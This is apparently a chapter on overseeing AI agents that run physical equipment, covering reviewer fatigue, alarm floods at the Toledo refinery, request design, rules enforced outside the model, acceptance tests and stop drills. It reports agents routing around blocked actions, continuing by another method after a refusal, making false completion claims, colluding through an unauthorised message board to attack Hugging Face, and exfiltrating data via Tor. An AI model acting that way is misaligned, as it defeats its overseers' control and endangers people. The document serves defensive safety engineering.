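Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users before running most commands. They approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

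A guard model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. If their errors had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people may do better with equipment they are responsible for, though a survey of 203 developers gives little support for this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of them often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action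 without close review more often than the others did.

Many users avoid confirmation requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with every request switched off. Other users write rules that allow whole classes of commands, and OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed any command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything. A rule on the rig that allowed any command beginning with "valve" would be similarly broad. In 290 reports of agents damaging files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 cases, 80 of which involved automatic approval.

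As users gain experience, they seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports from the same study that this share exceeds 40% by about 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. Watching comes too late for an action that can't be undone, such as draining hot liquid.

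### Trust after a long run of correct requests

After approving 100 hot drains on the rig, all of them correct, an operator can be 95% confident only that the agent's error rate is below about 3%. If 3% of its requests were mistakes, there would still be a $0.97^{100} \approx 5\%$ chance of 100 correct ones in a row. A 3% error rate is high for an action that can scald someone, even though it would be natural to stop checking by then. Like the calibrated thresholds in the previous section, this bound holds only while conditions stay the same.

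A harness also shouldn't stop requesting confirmation just because a person has approved many actions in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### Too little information

A careful person can still approve a dangerous action if the request leaves out what makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine in the request, but the file contains rows the user didn't want sent.

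They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them violating what the user had asked for, and varied what the requests showed:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
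| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after adjustment the difference from the full log could be anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

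### Alarm floods and the Toledo refinery fire

For decades, control-room operators have dealt with too many messages. Under industry guidance, one operator can handle at most about 10 alarms in 10 minutes. On 20 September 2022, the alarm rate at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, stayed at or above that level for nearly 12 hours, and two workers died.

According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a leak that morning shut down one unit and destabilised others. At 5:41 p.m., an operator opened a valve to relieve an overfull drum. This sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, towards an out-of-service part of the plant, and it overflowed into a second drum that normally holds fuel gas. The second drum's high-level alarm, marked as high priority, sounded at 6:10, but no operator radioed for help until 6:17. The console received 55 alarms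 in those seven minutes.

The workers outside had orders to drain the drum "as fast as you guys can". Two of them, brothers, released the liquid onto the ground, perhaps believing it was a water-based solution that doesn't burn. The vapour caught fire at 6:46 and killed them both. The valve that fed the overflow stayed open until 7:04. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024) puts the release at over 23,000 pounds (about 10 tonnes) of naphtha and the damage at about $597 million.

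The console recorded 3,712 alarms over those 12 hours. The most frequent one in the last hour, for high flow into the second drum, pointed to the source of the liquid. It sounded 22 times in one minute, and the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The operators had the information they needed but couldn't pick it out from the other alarms. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* similarly lists an excessive number of alarms among the causes of an earlier refinery accident, in Wales in 1994, along with attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

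Alarms and an agent's requests for approval compete for the same person's attention. An agent that asks when readings are unusual will probably ask most often during a plant upset, when alarms are also most frequent. Monthly averages can hide these peaks. The Toledo console averaged only 5 to 8 alarms an hour in early 2022, and the CSB points out that a plant could have one seven-hour alarm flood every month and still meet the industry target. Whoever monitors an agent's requests should therefore track how many arrive in the busiest ten minutes as well as the average. The refinery now reviews every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to the CSB's *Board Action Report*.

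Reducing the load on the person can help. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the scenario with an alarm flood, those with prioritised alarms let the reactor overheat less often than those without, although they adjusted the cooling less accurately. The groups' errors did not differ in the two easier scenarios.

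Some processes leave a person no time to respond, however well designed the request is, so an interlock has to handle these cases. According to industry guidance quoted by the CSB, unburnt fuel can build up to a dangerous level in less than 10 seconds after a furnace loses its flame. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took longer than that with every kind of request.

### Losing the skill to judge

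An operator who has never heated the rig's tank by hand may not know that the water normally warms by about 4 °C in three minutes. If the agent reports a rise of 1 °C and asks to heat for longer, the operator may well approve when they should inspect the heater. As agents take over routine runs, operators get less of the experience they need to judge unusual ones.

An example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected in 2009 after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and it hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

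Toledo had a related problem, but its operators had never had the chance to learn the skill. The CSB found that operators often qualified with little or no experience of upsets on their unit, and that the refinery had no simulator for it. Regular manual runs and practice on a simulator would help an agent's reviewers maintain the skill.

### How many dangerous actions get past a reviewer

A reviewer's attention is limited, so flagging more actions can make review worse. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. A broad rule sends 200 of them to a reviewer, who gets tired and catches 60% of the dangerous ones. A narrow rule sends only 20, and the reviewer catches 90%.

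| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 20 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 9 | 8 |
| Dangerous actions caught | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Dangerous actions approved | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Dangerous actions never flagged | 1 | 2 |
| **Dangerous actions that pass** | **4.6** | **2.8** |

If $f$ is the number of dangerous actions flagged and $c$ the share that the reviewer catches, the number that pass is

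$$10 - f\,c.$$

The narrow rule does better here only because fewer requests are assumed to make the reviewer more accurate. If the reviewer caught 90% of the errors sent for review under both rules, the broad rule would let through 1.9 errors, fewer than the narrow rule. The two rules tie when the reviewer with 200 requests catches 80%, since $9 \times 0.8 = 7.2$, the number caught under the narrow rule. If the reviewer caught 60% under both, the narrow rule would let through 5.2, more than the broad rule.

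Asking people to confirm fewer actions doesn't always make their decisions more accurate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed every action individually. Others first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who wrote them approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for those who reviewed every action.

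If reviewers caught as small a share of dangerous requests as the Claude Code testers did, the choice of rule would hardly matter. Of the 10 dangerous actions, 9.6 would pass under the broad rule, at a 5% catch rate, and 8.6 under the narrow rule, at 17%. An engineer therefore needs to measure how many dangerous requests the reviewers catch at the workload they will actually have.

The reviewer's time is easier to predict. The median decision took 33 seconds when requests stated the consequence. At that rate, 200 requests take 110 minutes and 20 requests take 11 minutes. The person supervising ten rigs in the previous section, who receives 80 requests an hour, would spend 44 minutes of every hour reviewing them.

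### What a request should contain

A request that says only "Open the drain for 180 seconds?" leaves the operator to find out everything else. A better one for the rig would read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task as given | "Heat 60 litres to 55 °C and keep it for this afternoon." |
| Present state | 60 litres on both instruments, 55 °C, heater off, inlet shut, readings 3 seconds old |
| Proposed change | Open the drain for 3 minutes |
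| Expected effect | Empties the tank and sends water at 55 °C into the open floor drain; replacing it takes 30 minutes |
| Deadline | 10 minutes from now |
| If nobody answers | The drain stays shut and the run ends |

The request should include the original instruction so that the operator can see that draining the tank conflicts with it. The harness should take the state from the instruments and the action from the command itself, not from the agent's description, because an agent that has misread the tank will describe it wrongly. Hossain and colleagues took the same precaution and also let reviewers open the records behind each statement. They recommend checking again if the action changes after review.

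The request should link to the log rather than include all of it, because a full log takes time to read and can bury the important line. If two instruments disagree, the request should show both readings. One of the level instruments on the Toledo drum was calibrated for the water-based solution, so a gap between the two readings was a sign of naphtha. The refinery has since added an alarm for that gap and now drains the drum automatically.

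### When nobody answers

A harness can treat silence in three ways. It can refuse the action and let the agent carry on, hold the equipment as it is and keep waiting, or go to the safe state. On the rig, the results depend on what is running when the agent asks:

| Situation and request | Refuse | Hold | Go to the safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water, everything off; asks to drain | Water stays in the tank | Water stays in the tank | Water stays in the tank, run ends |
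| Inlet open at 60 litres; asks to fill to 80 | Agent should shut the inlet | Level reaches 80 litres in 2 minutes | Inlet shuts |
| Heater on at 55 °C; asks to heat to 70 °C | Agent should switch the heater off | Water reaches 69 °C in 10 minutes | Heater goes off |

In the last two cases, holding is less cautious than it sounds, because it does almost exactly what the agent was asking permission to do. Holding suits a process like the reactor described earlier, whose controller keeps cooling it.

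After a person refuses a request, the agent chooses what to do next, and it may choose wrongly. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued using another method. An agent may also repeat its request, which at one step every 20 seconds means three requests a minute. The harness should therefore limit repeated requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar limit, under which the software stops the model and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the session has no person to ask, the software ends the process. Ending the process is adequate when the agent is working on files, but on the rig the harness must also run the stop sequence.

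The simplest solution is for the harness to shut the inlet and switch off the heater before it sends the request. The rig is then safe however long the answer takes, and a tank that loses 200 W cools by only half a degree in 10 minutes. If the process can't pause, the deadline for an answer has to leave enough time for the stop to take effect. When the tank holds 60 litres and the inlet is open, the water reaches the float switch in 3 minutes, so the harness should wait 2 minutes at most.

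### When review can work

Despite these results, a person's review may be useful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people do read substantial requests and sometimes reject them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were also less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

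Review should therefore work best when trained reviewers receive a small number of important requests, each with the facts needed to judge it. The evidence for that combination is indirect, because none of these studies followed trained operators reviewing an agent's actions over weeks of normal work. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 76% of unsafe requests when they saw the consequence, but each made only 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes, and half the requests were unsafe. A plant operator might see one unsafe request in a month.

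An engineer can test the reviewers on site by occasionally planting a dangerous request that the harness will not carry out, even if a reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the tests happen, but not when. If they catch 27 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is about 73% to 98%. They would have to refuse 29 planted requests in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90%. At one planted request a week, that takes more than six months, so it makes sense to run most of the tests on a simulator first and keep some for ordinary shifts, when the reviewer is busy with other work.

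## Enforcing the rules outside the model and testing them

Reviewers miss dangerous requests and agents misjudge their own work, so the most important rules have to hold even when both make mistakes. Whether a rule holds depends largely on where an engineer puts it. For example, the rig's heater must not run with less than 55 litres in the tank. An engineer could state this rule in the agent's prompt, check it in the harness or in the heater tool's code, enforce it in a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system, or wire a float switch to the heater.

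### Five places to put a rule

| Where the rule sits | What it covers | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whatever the model applies it to | A model that misreads, forgets or ignores it |
| Harness | Every tool call from this agent | Other programs, and anything after the harness crashes |
| Tool code | Every call to the tool, from any harness | Code that reaches the controller another way |
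| Control-system gateway | Every command from the agent's side of the network | Permitted commands at the wrong moment, and programs on the other side |
| Controller or firmware | Every command to the device | Faults in its own sensors, and correct commands for the wrong job |

Putting a rule in a prompt does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Du and colleagues advise treating the agent as a fallible operator, because a model may misinterpret a written limit or apply it wrongly. Many harnesses also compress the conversation history when it grows too long, which can remove a limit stated at the start. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) raised this problem in August 2026, suggested repeating critical instructions, and told organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

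A check in the harness applies no matter how the model arrived at a command, but it has no effect on a script that someone runs from another computer. A check in the tool's code protects the equipment whichever harness calls the tool, but an agent that can write and run programs may be able to bypass the tool and reach the controller directly. Du and colleagues therefore want any scripts supplied to an agent to go through the same access-controlled tools and never open their own connection to the instrument. Agent-written code should run under an account that can access only the files, devices and network services it needs.

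Physical limits belong in firmware or the control system wherever possible, and in fixed tool code otherwise. But these lower layers have less information. A float switch can block the heater at 20 litres, but it can't account for who needs the hot water this afternoon. Rules that depend on the job have to sit in the harness or the prompt, or with a person, where they are easier to break.

### Limits recommended at the Advanced Photon Source

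Du and colleagues list fixed limits that include travel ranges, speeds, accelerations, exposure times, forbidden combinations of instrument states and command rates. The software should reject any request outside these limits before it reaches the hardware.

Their most robust barrier is a dedicated gateway for agents in EPICS, the control software at the Advanced Photon Source and many other accelerators. By default, the gateway lets agents read a named set of channels and write to none. Engineers then allow writes to the few channels that a particular job needs. The restriction holds whichever harness or script is running, even if someone changes the agent's code. The facility can also log and slow the agent's traffic at the gateway without affecting anyone else's.

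On the rig, such a gateway could let the agent read every sensor but write only to the inlet valve and the heater. This would stop the agent from opening the drain or changing the watchdog's timeout. But because the heater is a permitted channel, the gateway would still pass a command to switch it on at 10 litres, so the rig also needs the float switch for that case.

#### Who holds the lock

The shared lock described earlier works only if every program has to go through it. At the Advanced Photon Source, for example, the tool server BAIT MCP sends an agent's commands to the queue server, which rejects device changes during a scan because the change and the scan need the same single slot. That protection covers only commands that go through the queue server. If an operator moves a motor by hand, or a second program sends commands to EPICS directly, the queue server has no record of it.

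BAIT MCP also has two tools that act on the equipment as soon as the agent calls them, without an approval step. Its designers deliberately left approval to the harness so that the policy is in one place where the operator can see it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a harness without an approval step will let the agent move hardware without review. Anyone who combines a tool server and a harness from different suppliers should therefore test that at least one of them requires approval before the hardware moves.

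#### Rate limits and operator override

A limit on the command rate should never block commands that move the equipment towards its safe state. Suppose the rig's controller accepts at most ten valve commands an hour, and an agent mistakenly keeps opening and shutting the inlet valve until its tenth command leaves it open. If the limit also applied to shutting the valve, the agent couldn't close it.

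Du and colleagues also want operators to be able to override the agent immediately. On the rig, once someone has used the manual switch, the controller should reject the agent's commands until that person hands control back. A harness can apply the same rule only if it receives a signal that the switch has moved.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

Engineers usually write harness checks as ordinary code, which other people may find hard to review. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, propose a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. This is how the heater rule could look:

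```
rule @heater_needs_water
trigger heater_on
check !level_at_least(55)
enforce invoke_action(stop_sequence)
        stop
end
```

When the agent tries to switch on the heater, the software checks the level before carrying out the command. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies if the level is below 55 litres. If it does, the software runs the stop sequence and ends the agent's run.

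In AgentSpec, "stop" ends only the agent's run, so an open inlet valve would stay open. The language also lets a rule ask the user whether to proceed, or tell the model which rule it has broken and have it plan a corrective action.

Each condition should also be written so that it returns the safe answer when data are missing or out of date. AgentSpec applies a rule only if every condition in it is true. If the engineer had written "level_below(55)" and the level sensor stopped reporting, the condition might return "false", so the rule would not apply and the heater would turn on. With "not at least 55", a missing reading blocks the heater.

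Rules can also trigger when the agent tries to finish, which is a convenient time for the completion check. The version built on LangChain checks rules only before an action, after its result and at the end of the run. If the model hangs, the run doesn't reach the next check, so the watchdog is still necessary.

#### Results on household robots and vehicles

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on simulated household tasks in ten categories of hazard, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The table shows how often the agent carried out the instruction for some of the hazards and for safe tasks.

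| Type of task | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage and dropping | 79% | 0% |
| Property damage | 69% | 0% |
| Appliance misuse | 50% | 0% |
| Fire hazard | 29% | 0% |
| Liquid and spill damage | 0% | 0% |
| Safe tasks | 59% | 54% |

The rules stopped every hazardous task and reduced the number of safe tasks the agent completed by about a thirteenth. This is a good result, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks they were testing. The test therefore shows that the language can express such rules and that the software applies them, but it doesn't measure how many hazards an engineer would forget to write a rule for.

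A second test is a better guide to that. In it, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the 250 hazardous tasks. Its rules caught 71% of the hazards, and 96% of what they flagged was hazardous. A current model's rules would probably miss fewer hazards, but any hazard not covered by a rule would still go undetected.

Wang and colleagues connected AgentSpec to Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, and replayed eight situations in which Apollo had broken traffic law or failed to finish its journey. With rules adopted from earlier work on the same situations, the vehicle complied in every run. When o1 wrote the rules without examples, it complied in five of the eight situations. The rules seldom stopped the vehicle. One, for example, increases the distances for following, yielding and overtaking when a vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres. A process that is dangerous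 to stop, such as a reactor that needs cooling, also needs rules that adjust its operation rather than halt it.

### What the runtime-governance study measured

AgentSpec mostly checks actions before they happen. The monitoring layer described earlier, which Qin and colleagues tested in April 2026, also checks them while they are under way. The full experiment involved no robot and compared six methods on eight simulated tasks, with five random seeds and 1,000 trials for each combination, for a total of 240,000 logged decisions.

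The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions and recovered from 90.7% of failures. Other methods that checked actions in advance intercepted unauthorised ones equally well. Only the new layer detected violations during execution, and it caught 61.3% of them.

That last figure reflects a setting in the simulation. Qin and colleagues set the detectors to catch 60% of violations on average, and they prove that the overall detection rate should then be about 60%. The experiment confirms that the software behaves as designed, but it can't show how often a real monitor would notice that a gripper has slipped or a valve has stuck. An engineer has to measure that by causing such faults on purpose.

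Repeated checks by a monitor help when its misses are independent. If it catches 60% of violations on each check, it catches $1 - 0.4^3 \approx 94\%$ within three checks. Repetition doesn't help if a stuck sensor causes the misses, because every check fails for the same reason.

Qin and colleagues also prove that no command can reach the equipment without passing their checks, and they found no exceptions in their logs. The 3.8% of unauthorised actions that got through must therefore have been approved by the checks. The proof assumes that the equipment accepts commands only from the monitoring layer. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but a facility where operators, scripts and agents share the instruments needs a gateway or a lock to enforce it, and someone has to test that the gateway or lock works.

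### Blocked actions and unfinished jobs

When a rule blocks one action, the agent can still try another. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and consider this the most consequential finding. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

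The same thing could happen on the rig. Suppose the tank holds 60 litres at 55 °C, the task is to bring the water down to 40 °C, and a rule forbids hot drains. The agent opens the inlet instead and dilutes the water. Every command is permitted. After 30 litres of cold water, the tank is at

$$\frac{60 \times 55 + 30 \times 20}{90} \approx 43\ ^\circ\text{C},$$

and the float switch trips at 90 litres. The rule prevented a scald, but the run still ended in a protective trip, with the wrong amount of water at the wrong temperature.

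The evidence for the general claim is thin, coming from a single study done in office-style software. Dantas and colleagues want that study repeated, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty. The study's measure also counts a task that ends safely but unfinished as a failure, the same as one that ends unsafely. On physical equipment these outcomes are very different, since a tank left cold with everything switched off is only a minor problem.

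The objection is still a good reason to score whole runs rather than blocked actions. An engineer should separately count the runs that finish the job safely, those that end safely with the job undone, and those that reach an unsafe state. The limit on repeated blocks described earlier also helps, because it keeps the agent from looking indefinitely for a gap in the rules.

Rules that cover whole plans would be better, but Dantas and colleagues list them among the most important open problems. Another problem is getting the rules right. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A valid rule can still forbid the wrong thing, so someone has to test each rule with commands it should block and commands it should allow.

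### An acceptance test for the rig

An acceptance test deliberately causes the failures before an agent runs unattended. The limits below assume the settings from earlier sections: a 60-second controller watchdog that any command resets, a reading every 20 seconds, and a 10-minute deadline for requests.

| Test | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cut off while filling | Kill the harness with the valve open at 60 litres | Watchdog shuts the valve, level stays below 70 litres |
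| Agent cut off while heating | Kill the harness with the heater on | Watchdog switches the heater off |
| Frozen sensor | Hold the level signal constant during filling | Run stops after three identical readings, about 7 litres |
| Slow network | Delay all messages by 90 seconds | Watchdog acts, and the controller rejects the late commands |
| Unanswered request | Let the agent ask to drain, and don't reply | Inlet shut, heater off, drain stays shut, run ends after 10 minutes |
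| Stop during a long job | Order a stop 10 minutes into a 30-minute heating call | Heater current falls to zero, and no queued job starts |
| Bypass | Send "heater on" at 20 litres straight from the agent's computer | Gateway or float switch blocks it |

The cut-off tests should cover every state in the earlier stop-sequence table, including the harmless ones, because a stop can also do damage. They should also include stops in the middle of a step. The most awkward moment is after the harness has sent "open the valve" but before it has received a reply.

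The slow-network test often reveals a related fault, in which a command sent before the stop arrives after it. If the controller accepts a delayed "open the valve" once the stop sequence has finished, the tank starts to fill with nobody in charge. Commands should carry a timestamp and a run number, and the controller should refuse any that are too old or belong to a run that has ended.

#### What to record

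Each test should record how long the system takes to reach a safe state. The clock starts when the tester causes the fault and stops when separate instruments, not the harness's log, show no heater current and a closed valve.

The shutoff times also help identify which protection acted. The agent sends something every 20 seconds, so killing the harness at a random moment should trip the watchdog 40 to 60 seconds later. If the valve shuts after 5 seconds, something else shut it and the watchdog hasn't been tested. If it shuts after 90 seconds, some other program may be resetting the timer. The longest time matters more than the average because the overflow depends on the worst case.

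The test should also include ordinary runs. For each one, the tester compares the agent's claim with the completion check and an independent measurement, and records false completion claims and missed stops. It helps to record separate rates for the false claims the agent makes and those the check accepts, because only the accepted ones reach the person who uses the water.

### How many runs are enough

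Suppose the rig completes 300 test runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of that is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

So 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, and nothing stronger. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of runs. One failure weakens the claim considerably:

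| Runs | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

If one run in 300 fails, the tester needs about 170 more clean runs to bring the upper bound on the failure rate back to 1%. If the fault is fixed, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

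Ten rigs that each complete two runs an hour make 160 runs in an eight-hour day, so a 1% failure rate would mean one or two failures a day. That may be acceptable if a failure means lukewarm water, but not if it means a scald. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, or 15,000 hours on one rig. Testing the agent therefore can't justify relying on it to control a serious hazard. The float switch and the thermal cut-out have to do that, and they are much quicker to test. Someone can lift the float by hand 300 times in an afternoon, although only repeat tests over the following months will show whether limescale is making it stick.

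The 300 runs also have to resemble real use. If they all start with an empty tank at 20 °C, they provide little evidence about a run that starts half full. If the tester divides them equally among six kinds of fault, each kind gets 50 runs, and 50 clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate for that kind is below 5.8%.

### When a change requires a new test

Test results belong to the combination that produced them. This is roughly what each change invalidates:

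| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, including a supplier's update | Ordinary runs, false-claim and missed-stop rates, response times |
| Prompt, tool description or stored instructions | Ordinary runs, false-claim and missed-stop rates |
| Harness or tool code | Every test in the acceptance table |
| Sensor, valve, heater or controller | Every test that uses the part, and the limits based on it |
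| Different liquid, amount or temperature | Limits, end condition and watchdog setting, then all tests |

Even if a new model scores better on every benchmark, it needs the full 300 runs for the engineer to keep claiming a failure rate below 1%. The model's speed matters as well as its judgement, because the watchdog's timeout depends on that speed. It is reasonable to start with 59 runs. If none fails, the failure rate is probably below 5%, and the rig can run under supervision while the number of test runs rises to 300.

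Du and colleagues describe harnesses that automatically switch to a local model when the main one is unreachable. They want the switch to be visible to the user or to require a person's approval. They also note that saving the state of a run doesn't guarantee that another model will continue it in the same way. An untested fallback model should therefore not take over partway through filling a tank. The harness can run the stop sequence instead.

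Even small edits to a prompt are worth retesting. Removing the warnings about premature success from the prompts in the household tests described earlier changed scores by at most 4.8 percentage points. That is a small effect for a benchmark, but it is nearly five times the failure rate that 300 runs are meant to rule out.

Rules enforced outside the model are easier to maintain. A new model or prompt doesn't affect the float switch or the controller's time limits, so their test results remain valid. This is a practical reason, apart from safety, to move rules to lower layers, such as the controller or hardware.

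### Stop drills for groups of agents

A stop that works for one agent may fail for ten. If each agent has a 99% chance of stopping in time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$. For 100 agents, it is about 37%.

Agents can also affect one another. During OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, and no physical equipment was involved. Based on this episode, the commentary recommends that organisations run stand-down drills while agents are working as a team, ordering them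 to stop and then checking that they have lost access and are doing nothing.

On ten rigs that share a queue and a lock, a drill could go like this:

1. Start all ten agents on ordinary jobs, at different stages.
2. Order the stop without warning, from the control that operators would really use.
3. Withdraw every agent's lock and credentials, and hold the queue.
4. Measure the time until the last valve is shut and the last heater is off.
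5. Watch for 30 minutes for late commands, queued jobs or new runs.
6. Restart one rig, with fresh readings and a person's approval.

The watching period is needed because another agent may find a stopped rig's unfinished task and resume it, which would normally be helpful. Stopping everything at once can also cause a disturbance. For example, ten inlet valves shutting together may send a pressure surge through the shared water pipe, so the drill should include checking the pipework.

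The stop should cover related runs as well as the one that caused the alarm. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this on 28 July 2026, after monitoring showed data leaving one of its test systems through the anonymity network Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real software project, and stopped all related evaluations.

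#### Pulling the plug

The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A few weeks earlier, its chief technology officer had said in an NCSC statement on recent incidents that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough. The advice says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt agents immediately, as Turner quotes it. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC suggests controls that also restrict network access and cut the link between the agent and the model.

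The advice is about cyber security in general and needs an addition for physical equipment. Cutting the agent off from its model stops new decisions but leaves the rig's valve open. Cutting the harness off from the network can be worse, because the stop sequence may need that network to reach the controller. The stop sequence has to either finish before the connection is cut or run on the controller's side of the cut. If neither is possible, only the watchdog will shut the valve, up to a minute later.

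An opinion article in Gulf News describes OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts: staff pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That wait may be reasonable for software, but the rig's tank overflows four minutes after it passes 60 litres with the valve open, so on equipment the stop should come before the investigation.

The NCSC also advises giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, so that the organisation can withdraw one agent's access without locking out the operators. It suggests that organisations may want to run agents only in office hours at first, and add nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

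### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires a machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop as a backup to other protection, not a substitute for it. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its moving parts. If the work requires power to stay on, the machine must monitor the stopped condition, much as in a category 2 stop.

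The regulation adds requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves or that work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time. A robot arm clearly counts as a machine under the regulation, but the rig may not, because little on it moves except a valve. Machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories are exempt. Someone who adds an agent to an existing robot cell should check whether this counts as a substantial modification, because that can make them legally responsible as the manufacturer.

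Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. These include certain safety components of regulated products and of critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity supply. The Act does not cover AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so an agent at a research beamline may well be exempt while a similar one at a waterworks is not.

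The Act as adopted in 2024 set application dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and lawmakers then debated whether machinery should come under the Act directly. The original dates may have changed, so plans should be checked against the current consolidated text.

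Where Article 14 applies, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that only ended the agent's process would not bring the rig to a safe halt.
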